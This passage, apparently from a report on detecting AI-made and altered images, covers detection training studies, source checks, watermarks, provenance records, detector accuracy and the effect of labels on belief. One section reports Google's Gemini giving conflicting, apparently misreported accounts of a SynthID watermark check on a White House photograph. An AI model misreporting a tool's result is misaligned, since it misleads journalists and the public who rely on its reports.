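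|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 16% | 1.3 | 68% | 17% | 1.4 |
| Written tips | 69% | 17% | 1.4 | 80% | 22% | 1.6 |
| Tips with pictures | 74% | 20% | 1.5 | 81% | 17% | 1.8 |
| Game | 66% | 19% | 1.3 | 78% | 25% | 1.4 |
| Feedback on ten pictures | 60% | 16% | 1.3 | 69% | 15% | 1.5 |
| How generators work | 64% | 16% | 1.4 | 72% | 20% | 1.4 |

Tips with pictures worked best in both experiments. They raised the hit rate by 13 points each time, and d′ also rose, so people had become better at telling the two kinds of picture apart. Written tips alone helped less.

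The game shows why hit rates need to be reported with false-alarm rates. In the repeat experiment, players caught 9 percentage points more of the synthetic pictures, but they also rejected 8 points more of the real ones. Their d′ was no higher than that of untrained people, so the game had made them more suspicious but no better at telling synthetic pictures from real ones.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not generally make people more sceptical of real images, but their results don't establish this. They had planned to count a lesson as harmless if they could rule out a change of more than five points in accuracy on real photographs, and they couldn't do so for any lesson. For tips with pictures in the main experiment, the data fit anything from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine. The repeat experiment suggests that this lesson may well be harmless,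 but the inconclusive test is only weak evidence of that.

Feedback on ten pictures had no detectable effect in either experiment. More feedback may help, especially alongside advice. In an earlier experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, people without training averaged 48.2% accuracy. A separate group averaged 59.0% after seeing a short tutorial and receiving feedback throughout a test of 128 faces. Because that group had both, the effect of the tutorial can't be separated from that of the feedback.

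Advice about artefacts sometimes fails too. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2023), in *Testing human ability to detect 'deepfake' images of human faces*, tested how well people could detect faces generated by StyleGAN2. One group saw labelled examples beforehand, another read advice about common flaws, and a third read the advice and was reminded of it during the test. None did significantly better than a fourth group that had no help. Average accuracy ranged from about 60% to 64% across the four groups but from 30% to 85% across individual images, so it depended far more on the image than on the help people received.

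Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, but from a very low starting point. In five minutes of training, people saw flawed StyleGAN3 faces, such as one with a tooth in the exact middle of its mouth, and got feedback on ten more pictures. Ordinary viewers without training caught 31% of the synthetic faces and had a d′ of −0.49. A negative value means that they called real faces fake more often than synthetic ones. A separate group who took the training caught 51%, with a d′ of −0.07, so they showed little of this bias but still did no better than guessing.

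The same training raised the hit rate of super-recognisers, who have exceptional memory for faces, from 41% to 64% and their d′ from 0.02 to 0.74. They gained about as much as ordinary viewers, so Gray and colleagues suggested that super-recognisers' natural advantage comes from something other than spotting artefacts. A newsroom could recruit them to check suspicious portraits, but even after training they missed about a third of the fakes.

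### More catches and more false alarms

Rehman and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of the downside of extra suspicion. They had 184 people judge 16 faces, gave about half of them a lesson and the rest a coffee break, then showed everyone 16 more. The lesson taught people to inspect the ears, eyes, lower face, forehead and hair in turn, and to look for artefacts.

Afterwards, trained participants caught 79.1% of the synthetic faces, compared with 58.3% for the control group. But they also wrongly rejected 36.8% of the real faces, compared with 21.6%. Their overall accuracy was only 2.8 points higher, a difference that chance could explain. Their d′ was about 1.1, and the control group's was 1.0.

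In a feed where most pictures are genuine, that trade looks worse. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, use Bayes' rule to work out how often a viewer who suspects a video is right. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of videos that are fake, then:

share of suspicions that are correct = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

For any given p, this share rises only if h/f rises. In Rehman and colleagues' experiment, h/f was 2.7 for the control group and 2.1 for the trained group, so trained viewers' suspicions were less reliable than untrained viewers'.

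Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 pictures are synthetic. At these rates untrained viewers would catch 29 of them and wrongly doubt about 205 genuine pictures. Trained viewers would catch 40 and wrongly doubt 350. Training would add about 14 false alarms for each extra synthetic picture caught.

That may be worthwhile if people respond to a suspicion by checking the picture, but not if they simply dismiss it.

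### Warnings in advance

A warning takes less effort to give than a lesson because it only tells people that fakes are circulating. Lewis and colleagues tested one on 1,093 people in Britain using a deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, people who saw the deepfake were no more likely to say they had noticed something out of the ordinary than people who saw only genuine clips. The shares were 32.9% among those who saw the deepfake with four genuine clips and 34.1% among those who saw five genuine clips.

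The researchers told a third group that at least one of the five videos was fake, then asked which. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else. Nearly half picked more than one video, which counted as wrong even if the deepfake was among them. Of those who picked a single video, roughly two in five chose correctly, about twice the 20% expected by chance.

This warning was unusually precise. People are usually told only that deepfakes exist, and Lewis and colleagues cite earlier research in which such general warnings made people disbelieve real videos as well as fake ones. People who have read many articles about a president's AI posts have in effect already received a general warning about that president's account.

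### Looking, listening and knowing

Another idea is to teach people to combine several kinds of clue. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 adults aged 21 to 40 each judged four videos of public figures and ticked the clues they had used. The clues could be visual, such as a strange face, audible, such as an odd tone, or based on what they knew about the person.

People were no better at detecting fakes when they used more kinds of clue. They caught 82% of deepfakes using one kind, 81% using two and 71% using all three, but these differences could be due to chance. For genuine videos, accuracy rose from 62% with one kind to 82% with all three. Combining clues may therefore help people trust real footage, which would be valuable if other lessons are making them too suspicious. But nobody in this study was trained. People chose their own clues, and may have ticked more boxes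 when a video already seemed convincing.

The paper also gives an accuracy figure for each clue, but these figures match the share of judgments in which participants ticked the clue. For example, participants ticked "visual appearance" for 327 of the 390 deepfake judgments, or 84%, and the paper gives its accuracy as 84%. The same is true of all the other clues, so the figures measure only how popular each clue was, and someone designing a lesson can't use them to tell which clues worked.

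### Two weeks and five months

Geissler and colleagues tested people again after two weeks, with new pictures. In the main experiment, the group that had seen tips with pictures caught 68.4% of the fakes, compared with 63.5% for the control group, and the difference was no longer significant. In the repeat experiment, the figures were 77.5% and 68.9%, and the difference was still significant. The advantage had shrunk from 13 points to about 5 in the main experiment and about 9 in the repeat, so it faded quickly but had probably not disappeared.

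The October 2026 study looks much more encouraging. Participants repeated the final test five months after their lesson. The researchers found no significant decline for any generator, lesson or type of question, and concluded that the effects of training lasted.

The 342 people were divided among five generators and two lessons, leaving about 34 in each group, so a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed. The largest fall, from 76.3% to 69.0%, was among people who had taken the general lesson and were picking real faces from pairs that included a StyleGAN2 face. Their original group had scored 62.0% before the lesson, so about half of the gain may have been lost.

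The follow-up also reused the pictures from the earlier test. Few people would remember a stranger's face for five months, but if those pictures were easier than the ones shown before the lesson, that would still have raised scores at the follow-up. The researchers added 20 new pictures for this reason and report a similar pattern, although they treat it only as descriptive evidence. About a third of the original participants did not return, and those who did may have been the more interested ones.

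The largest improvement over the five months was among people who had taken the general lesson and judged single Stable Diffusion pictures, the group whose accuracy the lesson had lowered. Returning members of that group went from 79.8% to 86.2%, nearly matching the whole group's starting accuracy. Perhaps they improved because they had forgotten some of the lesson, though this change could also be chance.

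People are poor judges of whether training has helped them. In the October study, 89.9% of participants said the lesson had improved their ability to detect AI-generated content, including many in groups whose scores barely changed. After five months, participants most often reported using unnatural skin and an overly perfect look as clues.

The October lessons may have lasted better than Geissler and colleagues' tips because the October participants practised for longer. They watched a video, answered practice questions and read an explanation each time. They could also earn a bonus of £5 or £10 by scoring in the top 30% on the main test. A public information campaign could use a similar video, but probably couldn't pay bonuses.

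### Lessons for an altered photograph

None of these experiments taught people to recognise a real photograph with one part altered. Only the face differed in the arrest photograph, so three of the four groups in the October study's catalogue (style, background and accessories) would not have helped people spot the change. The catalogue's facial flaws come from entirely generated faces, and the researchers note that other kinds of deepfake will have different artefacts.

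The five tips would not have helped much either. Geissler and colleagues illustrated an implausible scene with the fake image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, but a woman crying as officers arrest her is plausible.

Teaching people to spot artefacts would have helped more with the Westbrook police's drugs photograph, because it contained incomprehensible text, which is on the list of tips. It is less clear whether this would have helped with the Kharg Island videos. Geissler and colleagues warn that tips about still images may not apply to video, and could make people falsely confident in judging it.

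An advance warning about the White House's account might have made people doubt its version of the arrest photograph. But a warning about government accounts in general would also have made them doubt the original, which was on Kristi Noem's account.

Comparing pictures is more promising. In the October study, people generally did better when they saw a real face next to a fake one, even though the two faces showed different people. The researchers recommend that apps and websites provide authentic pictures for comparison. For an altered photograph, the best picture to compare it with is the original.

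People must learn to check sources beyond the picture to find the original. Media literacy courses teach reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, and lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it. Geissler and colleagues describe such methods as potentially effective but slow, demanding and impractical for everyday use, and did not test them. They asked participants whether they had searched for any of the images online, and counted a yes as failing an honesty check. That was reasonable in a test of what people can detect by eye, but it excluded the method that exposed the arrest photograph.

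Lessons in checking sources would also need adjusting for official posts. Students often learn to begin by asking who is behind a claim. With an official account, they would then need to look for a second record of the event from someone else. That would take too long for most posts, but it is more realistic for the few that could change what people think about a crime, a war or an election.

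## Checking an official post with originals, watermarks and detectors

A sensible way to check a startling picture from an official account is to ask first whether the account really posted it, then whether an earlier version exists, then whether anything outside the picture confirms the event, and finally whether the file shows signs of AI. Many people start with the last question because uploading a picture to a detector takes seconds, but detectors are often unreliable and cannot establish who posted a picture.

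### Did the account post it?

In *Trump Did NOT Post 'Our Military Eats The Best'*, Thompson (2026) found that a screenshot of a Truth Social post attributed to President Trump was forged. People began sharing the screenshot on 30 August 2026. It showed a sailor with six fingers and a very full tray of food, with text that began "OUR MILITARY EATS THE BEST!" Trump's account does post similar pictures.

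The screenshot had a timestamp of 6:23 p.m. on 29 August. Trump's account showed posts at 5:36 and 10:35 that evening and none in between. Thompson, who works for Lead Stories, also searched for copies of the image. The earliest was an anonymous post on the message board 4chan at 12:25 the next afternoon. Copies appeared on Facebook and Reddit at 2:06, and a satirical X account that poses as a congressman shared the image at 5:33.

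The gap in the timeline is only weak evidence that the post was fake, because Trump's account has deleted posts before, including the medbeds video. The 18 hours without a known copy are stronger evidence, because reporters and critics watch the account closely and would probably have saved copies of a real post that evening, even if Trump had deleted it.

Trump did post an equally odd picture on 4 August, which showed him in uniform between the Second World War generals George Patton and Douglas MacArthur. Payne (2026), in *Trump DID Post AI-Generated Image Of Himself With Patton, MacArthur*, found it on Trump's account. Patton wears red shoulder boards like a Soviet officer's, and MacArthur's insignia show two different ranks.

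Thompson and Payne both tried a detector from the company Hive. It rated both the picture of the sailor and the picture of the generals 99.7% likely to be AI-generated. Both scores were right, but they didn't help determine which picture Trump had posted.

### Finding an earlier version

After confirming that a post is genuine, a checker looks for another copy of the picture. For the arrest photograph, that was the calm version Kristi Noem had posted 33 minutes before the White House posted the tearful one.

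Two pictures taken seconds apart can capture different expressions, so the checkers had to show that these were the same photograph. The Journal's *FACT FOCUS* (2026), an Associated Press fact-check, noted that the officer's badge hung in the same position in both and that the same lights shone through the curtain. In a separate article, Thompson used the verification plugin InVID-WeVerify to overlay the pictures. Even the pixelated blur hiding the officer's face matched. Somebody had added that blur after the photograph was taken, so both versions must have come from one edited file.

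An overlay can show that two versions differ, but not which is true. The earlier post is usually more likely to be the true one, though people sometimes hold an original back and publish it later. In this case, Levy Armstrong's lawyer said that a video her husband had shot disproved the White House's version. Fortune (2026) reported that she released her own video of the arrest the next day. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that such independent recordings are a reason to protect the public's right to film the police.

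Sometimes the official account has the original and other people spread the altered version. On 25 April 2026, a shooting disrupted the White House Correspondents' Association dinner at a Washington hotel. Trump posted genuine but low-quality security footage of a person running through a checkpoint. An X user sharpened it with AI and disclosed that the software "made up some things to fill in the gaps".

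Others shared the sharpened clip without that warning, according to *This isn't 'unedited raw security footage'* (Briceño, 2026). One Facebook post called it "unedited raw security footage". The conservative commentator Benny Johnson posted a copy that drew more than two million views, and he noted the use of AI in a follow-up post later that day.

Briceño compared the sharpened clip with Trump's version and found details that existed only in the sharpened one. An agent's cap turned into something like a beanie, and random letters appeared on uniforms. A black blob looked at times like furniture and at times like a kneeling agent in a tuxedo. Viewers who noticed these flaws and knew the footage had come from Trump could easily have concluded that the president had published a fake. They needed to check his original post to see that it didn't contain the flaws.

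### Evidence from outside the picture

An entirely AI-generated scene may have no original to find, so the checker has to look for other evidence that would exist if the event had happened. After the Kharg Island post, Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News and found no report of an actual attack.

How much that silence proves depends on how much evidence a real attack would have left. Ten minutes after the post, it proved very little. But ships' crews and satellites would see a fire at Iran's main oil terminal, and the fire would interrupt loading, so by the following afternoon the lack of any such evidence was close to conclusive that no attack had happened. The same silence would prove much less about a claimed strike on a single rocket launcher in the desert, because a real one might leave no public trace for days.

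Asking who would want to lie also helps. Iran's denial became more credible once an unnamed US official agreed with it, because US officials would have had a reason to confirm the strike if it had succeeded.

People also fake satellite images, even though these seem like an ideal independent check. DW's *Fact check* (2026) described manipulated and AI-generated aerial images spreading during the Iran war. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW that most people have "very limited familiarity" with satellite images. A checker should therefore get them from the satellite operator, or from a news organisation that got them there, and verify any screenshot found on social media.

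### How a watermark gets into a picture

If doubts remain, the file itself may contain evidence such as a watermark, a hidden signal that an AI company puts into its output. Google's SynthID is the best-known example. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. After the generator finishes a picture, a neural network called an encoder changes the pixels too slightly for people to see. Another network, the decoder, can later recognise those changes without an unmarked copy for comparison.

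The changes a watermark makes to a picture can also carry a short code, called a payload. Designers must balance the picture's quality, the length of the code and the mark's ability to survive editing. A strong mark is easy to detect after someone compresses or crops the picture, but viewers may notice it.

SynthID's designers also had to keep false positives very rare because they expect detectors to check much of what people share online. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarking systems at a setting where the detector flags 0.1% of unmarked images. At that rate, a platform that checked a million genuine photographs would wrongly flag about 1,000.

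Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. The designers wanted the watermark to survive everyday changes. They write that "achieving perfect security is impossible" and aimed to make deliberate attacks difficult and expensive. An attacker might try to remove the watermark from a synthetic picture, or forge one on a real photograph to make it look fake.

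OpenAI began adding SynthID marks to its images in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Google's public checker doesn't recognise OpenAI's marks, however, so people have to try each company's tool separately. EBU Spotlight (2026) reviewed five detectors that summer:

| Detector | What it looks for | Files | A known weakness |
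|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID marks from Google's tools, signed records | Images, audio, video | Missed a Google AI image in a photo of a screen |
| OpenAI | SynthID marks from OpenAI's tools, signed records | Images, audio | Cannot check video |
| Meta | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal | Images, audio, video | Missed some of Meta's images after cropping |
| TikTok | Marks and signed records from its parent company's tools | Images, video | Misses content made before the marks existed |
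| Nvidia | Statistical traces from many generators | Video | Gave EBU Spotlight mixed results |

Journalists have tried to get around the OpenAI tool's limit by uploading screenshots from videos. This may reveal a mark, but only if OpenAI's software marked the frames in a way its image detector can read.

Many companies have been slow to provide a detector. In August 2026, as laws in California and the European Union began to require detectors, the human rights organisation WITNESS and Indicator, a publication about online deception, examined 13 providers. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

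According to OpenAI's help page, a detected signal indicates that its tools generated or exported the content, but the event shown may still be real. The Westbrook police, for example, had seized the drugs in the photograph that they put through ChatGPT. A mark on that picture would have been a reason to ask for the original.

### Three answers about one photograph

On the day the White House posted the arrest photograph, The Intercept asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to check it for a SynthID mark. Its article *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes what happened over the next few hours.

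Reporters saved the file from the White House's X post and uploaded it to Gemini, along with Noem's version and a copy of the White House file that they had cropped and re-encoded to see whether a watermark would survive. Gemini's response cited SynthID results and stated that Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of both White House images, and that Noem's was apparently the original. The Intercept then published a story saying that the White House had doctored the photograph with Google's AI.

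A few hours later, a Google spokesperson said the company could not reproduce the result. The Intercept sent Google the files and ran the test again. This time Gemini's reply did not mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name, and called the White House picture "an authentic photograph". It also described Levy Armstrong as "looking stoic", which fits Noem's version but not the White House's.

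The reporters tried a third time less than an hour later. Gemini's reply now cited SynthID again, but stated that Google's AI had not made the picture and that the tool couldn't rule out other companies' AI.

Google repeatedly asked for the exact wording of the first prompt, which The Intercept had not saved, and never explained the discrepancy. Two days after publishing its story, The Intercept changed the headline and added the conflicting results.

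The second answer deserves little weight, because Gemini seems to have described the picture without running the watermark detector. The first and third answers are harder to reconcile. The detector may have detected a nonexistent watermark, or missed a real one, or Gemini may have misreported a correct result.

That last explanation became more plausible in July 2026, when Schenk (2026) reported a fault in Gemini in the article *Warning*. Schenk, a co-founder of Lead Stories, uploaded a generated picture of a robot and a real photograph of a fact-checker in one chat and asked about each. Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when he asked about the second. The same thing happened with videos and when he reversed the upload order, and colleagues reproduced the fault. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

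The fault doesn't fully explain The Intercept's results. Nobody has shown that it existed in January, and in the first test Gemini gave different answers about different pictures. But the fault proves that Gemini could misreport what the detector had found. Schenk recommended starting a new chat for every file until the fault was repaired. It would also help journalists to save the prompt and the complete reply.

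It remains uncertain which software changed the photograph. According to EFF, the New York Times used both Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to alter Noem's version and got nearly identical pictures, so either tool could have made the change. The Daily Herald reported that it was unclear whether the editor had used AI or more traditional methods. The comparison with Noem's post had already established that the picture was false, whichever method was used.

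### Signed records and how platforms lose them

A provenance record stores much more information than a watermark, but it is easier to lose. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose members include camera makers, AI companies and news organisations. These records are publicly known as Content Credentials.

When a camera or program that supports the standard saves a file, it attaches a list of facts, such as the camera model, the editing software or the AI system involved. It also calculates a hash, a short string of characters that depends on the file's exact contents, and signs the list and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate and recalculate the hash to see whether the contents have changed.

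This makes secret editing hard while the record is attached. Poynter, a journalism institute, explains that changing a single pixel breaks the match, so editors need software that records each legitimate change and signs the file again. But anyone can remove the whole record, and OpenAI notes that it can also disappear when people upload a file, convert it to another format or take a screenshot. OpenAI therefore uses SynthID, a mark in the pixels that can survive a screenshot, as a backup.

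Social media companies have often removed the records. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a clip with OpenAI's Sora and confirmed that its record included the phrase "Created using Generative AI". They posted it on eight platforms, including X, and all eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip might not be real, in a description that viewers had to click to see. X, then called Twitter, belonged to the C2PA until Elon Musk bought the company.

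Platforms can read a record and show viewers a label even if they then discard the data. In March 2026 Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The test did not include X.

Some of these failures came from companies storing the same information in different places. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says Meta's generator put its AI notice in a field that Instagram read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently ignored. Pinterest detected OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's.

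Government agencies could use the standard to protect their genuine photographs. In January 2025, the U.S. Department of Defense posted guidance on the Pentagon's media site that encourages organisations to start preparing to use Content Credentials and describes them as useful well beyond photojournalism. But an agency that signed its photographs and then posted them on X could not count on users there receiving the records.

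Even intact Content Credentials do not guarantee that a government's picture is truthful. Poynter compares them to a nutrition label, which tells people what is in something without promising that it is good. A press office could sign an altered picture with its own key, and the valid signature would prove only that the office stood behind the file, which viewers of an official account mostly know already. A signature from the camera that took the picture would be more useful, if the press office kept the record of every later edit.

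### What a missing mark means

If a detector finds no watermark or record, the picture may be a real photograph. It may also come from another company's generator, an older version that didn't add marks, or a downloadable model whose user skipped the marking step. Someone may also have destroyed the mark by cropping the picture too heavily, or removed it on purpose. OpenAI's tool therefore gives no definite result when it finds nothing.

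Suppose, for illustration, that half of the pictures people submit to a detector are synthetic. Half of those come from a generator whose watermark the detector can read, and it finds the watermark in 90% of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine photographs. A picture the detector flags would then be synthetic 99.8% of the time, but one it doesn't flag would still be synthetic about 36% of the time. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

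### Software that looks for traces

Hive's detector and many of its competitors are classifiers that don't depend on watermarks. Developers train these neural networks on large numbers of genuine and synthetic examples, and the networks learn which pixel patterns separate the two groups. The trained network then scores each new picture, and the company labels any picture above a chosen threshold as AI-generated. For video, some classifiers average the scores of individual frames, while others also analyse changes between frames.

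Researchers often rate classifiers by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic item scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Suppose two synthetic clips score 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The synthetic clip scores higher in three of the four pairs of one synthetic and one genuine clip, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes if the company sets its threshold badly.

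Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors on DF26, their collection of public speakers. All nine were trained on FaceForensics++, an older set of manipulated faces. Two that analyse changes between frames, DFD-FCG and PwTF-DVD, had AUROCs of 94.3% and 92.3% on a collection of face swaps and similar manipulations, but only 49.8% and 63.1% on DF26. The best of the nine on DF26, GenD-PE, had an AUROC of 69.7%.

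The volunteers' d′ in the same study corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 71%, about the same as the best of these detectors, although the volunteers and detectors were not tested on exactly the same clips.

However, people and software made mistakes on different clips. Three of the detectors had AUROCs of about 80% to 84% on the LTX 2.3 clips that began with a genuine frame, which had fooled the volunteers most often. On Grok Imagine's clips, which the volunteers had found easiest, eight of the nine detectors scored below 50%, meaning they usually rated the genuine clip as more suspicious than the generated one. A newsroom could reasonably use both human reviewers and detectors, and treat a warning from either as a reason to investigate.

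PwTF-DVD did better on official statements (72.3%) than on people talking casually to a camera (60.1%). But all the synthetic official statements came from downloadable generators, and the detector generally did better on videos from those than from commercial ones, so the gap doesn't mean that podium speeches are easier to check.

Old training data caused much of the failure. The researchers retrained GenD-PE on synthetic official statements from one downloadable generator at a time, with these results on the other kinds of clip:

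| Training data | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Average, including downloadable generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older face manipulations | 66.5% | 71.0% | 76.6% | 88.3% | 76.0% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8% | 69.9% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 82.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5% | 50.6% | 80.5% | 87.8% | 76.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7% | 65.5% | 73.0% | 74.3% | 72.3% |

Training on HunyuanVideo made the detector excellent at recognising Grok Imagine and Veo clips, which it had never seen, but no better at recognising Kling clips. Training on LTX made it worse on average. The results are encouraging for companies that keep their detectors up to date, but developers can't tell in advance which training data will help with a new generator.

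Commercial detectors have similar gaps. For The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), reporters ran more than 1,000 scans on over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many tools caught a simple generated picture of two people laughing, although ChatGPT failed to identify it as a picture it had just made. The tools had more trouble with an invented seaside port, possibly because some detectors learn mostly from faces. They did better with genuine images than with fakes.

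Most of the detectors tried on the White House's altered arrest photograph judged it to be real. One, Resemble.AI, found signs of manipulation in it and judged Noem's version genuine, according to EFF. Detectors were much more useful for the Kharg video. Lead Stories tried three, and all rated it as likely AI-generated, which matched the other evidence.

### Notes from other users

Most people who see a post will never run these checks, but they may see the findings of someone who has. X's Community Notes system lets users propose a short correction to appear under a post. Other users rate the proposed note, and X shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to flood its opponents' posts with corrections, but gathering the ratings takes time.

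The White House's arrest photograph received a note calling it "digitally altered", according to PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026). The note was easy to check because anyone rating it could look at the original in Noem's post. A note disputing the Kharg video in its first hour would have had no original to link to.

Lead Stories published its comparison of the two photographs within five hours of the White House's post, which is fast for a fact-check. But by that afternoon, people had already seen the altered picture about 2.5 million times, according to the Daily Herald. Anyone who scrolled past the post before the note appeared would have missed the note, as would anyone who received the picture as a screenshot in a group chat.

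## What synthetic posts, labels and corrections do to belief

People who accept that a video is fake can still think worse of the person in it. In experiments, labels and warnings lower belief in synthetic media, but usually only modestly, and some also affect belief in unlabelled posts or genuine footage. Politicians can exploit the doubt that fakes create by claiming that real evidence against them is fake.

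### Influence that survives a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people what looked like secret footage of an invented local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. They made a genuine version with an actor and a deepfake version with another actor's face. In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

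In the second of their three experiments, 275 Americans each watched one version. Some first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Others read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and the rest read no warning. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), where 0 meant "impossible to say". People who saw the control version gave an average rating of −0.29. The other averages were:

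| Video | No warning | General reminder | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the average rating 2.43 points above the control group's. With the specific warning, the increase was 0.91 points, a little over 60% smaller. Each group had fewer than 50 people, and the remaining effect could be anywhere from very small to large.

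Some people discounted the warning because they didn't believe it, but others believed it and still relied on the video. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who read the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, yet more than half of those 52 used what Carter said in it to conclude that he was guilty. The third experiment used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. Among people who saw the deepfake, 88% of those who had no warning believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56% of those who were warned.

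A fairly serious objection to these results is that Carter does not exist. Participants were judging a fictional character, and some may have treated the confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out, although nothing in participants' written explanations pointed to it. The average of 0.62 is also closer to mild suspicion than to firm belief.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read a briefing about an invented hit-and-run, which included a statement on road safety by a local politician. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named that politician as the driver. Viewers who had read a specific warning thought him less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than people who had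 read only the briefing.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The video still had about half as much influence on viewers who were warned and heard the bad introduction as on unwarned viewers who heard the good one.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep relying on an accusation after a warning because they dislike gaps in a story, and the warning removes the only suspect without offering another. If that is right, a correction should work better when it also tells people what really happened. Kristi Noem's original photograph did this for the altered arrest picture by showing Nekima Levy Armstrong's actual expression. An "altered with AI" label alone would have left people wondering what she had looked like.

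Videos that viewers find unconvincing can also do damage. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, participants rated a deepfake of a politician as having low credibility, but it still gave them a false belief and worsened their opinion of the politician. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in which fact-checks did not undo all of the harm to a politician's reputation.

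Video may add less to the effect of a false claim than people assume. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) compared homemade political deepfakes with synthetic audio and text among 443 people. The deepfakes planted false memories of invented scandals and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than text. On that evidence, President Trump's caption about Kharg Island "being blown to smithereens" might have misled many people without any video.

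The same researchers also tested their debriefing on 300 people and found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories. A debriefing corrects much more than a label does, because the people who invented the scandal explain that they made it up. The Westbrook police did something similar when they published their original photograph of the drugs with an explanation. Outside fact-checkers can't do this, because they don't know who made a picture or why.

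### The wording of a label

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran the largest test of label wording. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one post containing a misleading AI-generated picture that had circulated online, either without a label or with one of several labels. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's claim.

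| Label | Experiment | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | First | −0.14 |
| "False", citing fact-checkers | First | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | First | −0.27 |
| Digitally altered and could mislead | Second | −0.28 |
| Generated with AI and could mislead | Second | −0.34 |

If belief follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people down about six places, and a drop of 0.34 would move them down about 13. Both drops are small, considering that every claim was false.

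The label "Manipulated" reduced belief more than "AI-Generated" did, probably because people read it as an accusation. The difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, telling people that AI had made a picture reduced belief about as much as telling them that the picture could mislead.

The label's wording mattered more for sharing. The plain "AI-Generated" label had no detectable effect on people's willingness to share a post in either experiment. In the first experiment, all three labels that did not mention AI reduced that willingness. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews research on labels, likewise concludes that warnings about harm are better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. Both experiments measured only what people said they would share.

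People have many reasons to share a picture they don't believe is real. A supporter who shares a picture of Trump wearing a crown presumably knows it isn't a photograph, and so would learn nothing from an AI label.

Labels may also do little when a post makes an argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three cases.

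That seems reasonable, because a photograph is evidence only if a camera recorded the scene, while an argument can be good whoever wrote it. An AI label on the Kharg video would have removed the only visible evidence for the attack, but the same label on the video of Hakeem Jeffries in a sombrero would not have corrected its false claim about healthcare for immigrants.

None of the labels in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments identified which part of a picture was false. This information matters more for a realistic alteration than for a fully invented scene. An "AI-generated" label on the arrest photograph could have made people doubt that the arrest had happened, while a label reading "The White House's version adds tears" would have corrected the one false detail.

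The effect of AI labels may also weaken as people get used to them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on text with a representative sample of British adults. The labels made the text seem less accurate, but the effect was smaller when the researchers had first drawn people's attention to the use of AI in writing.

### When unlabelled posts seem truer

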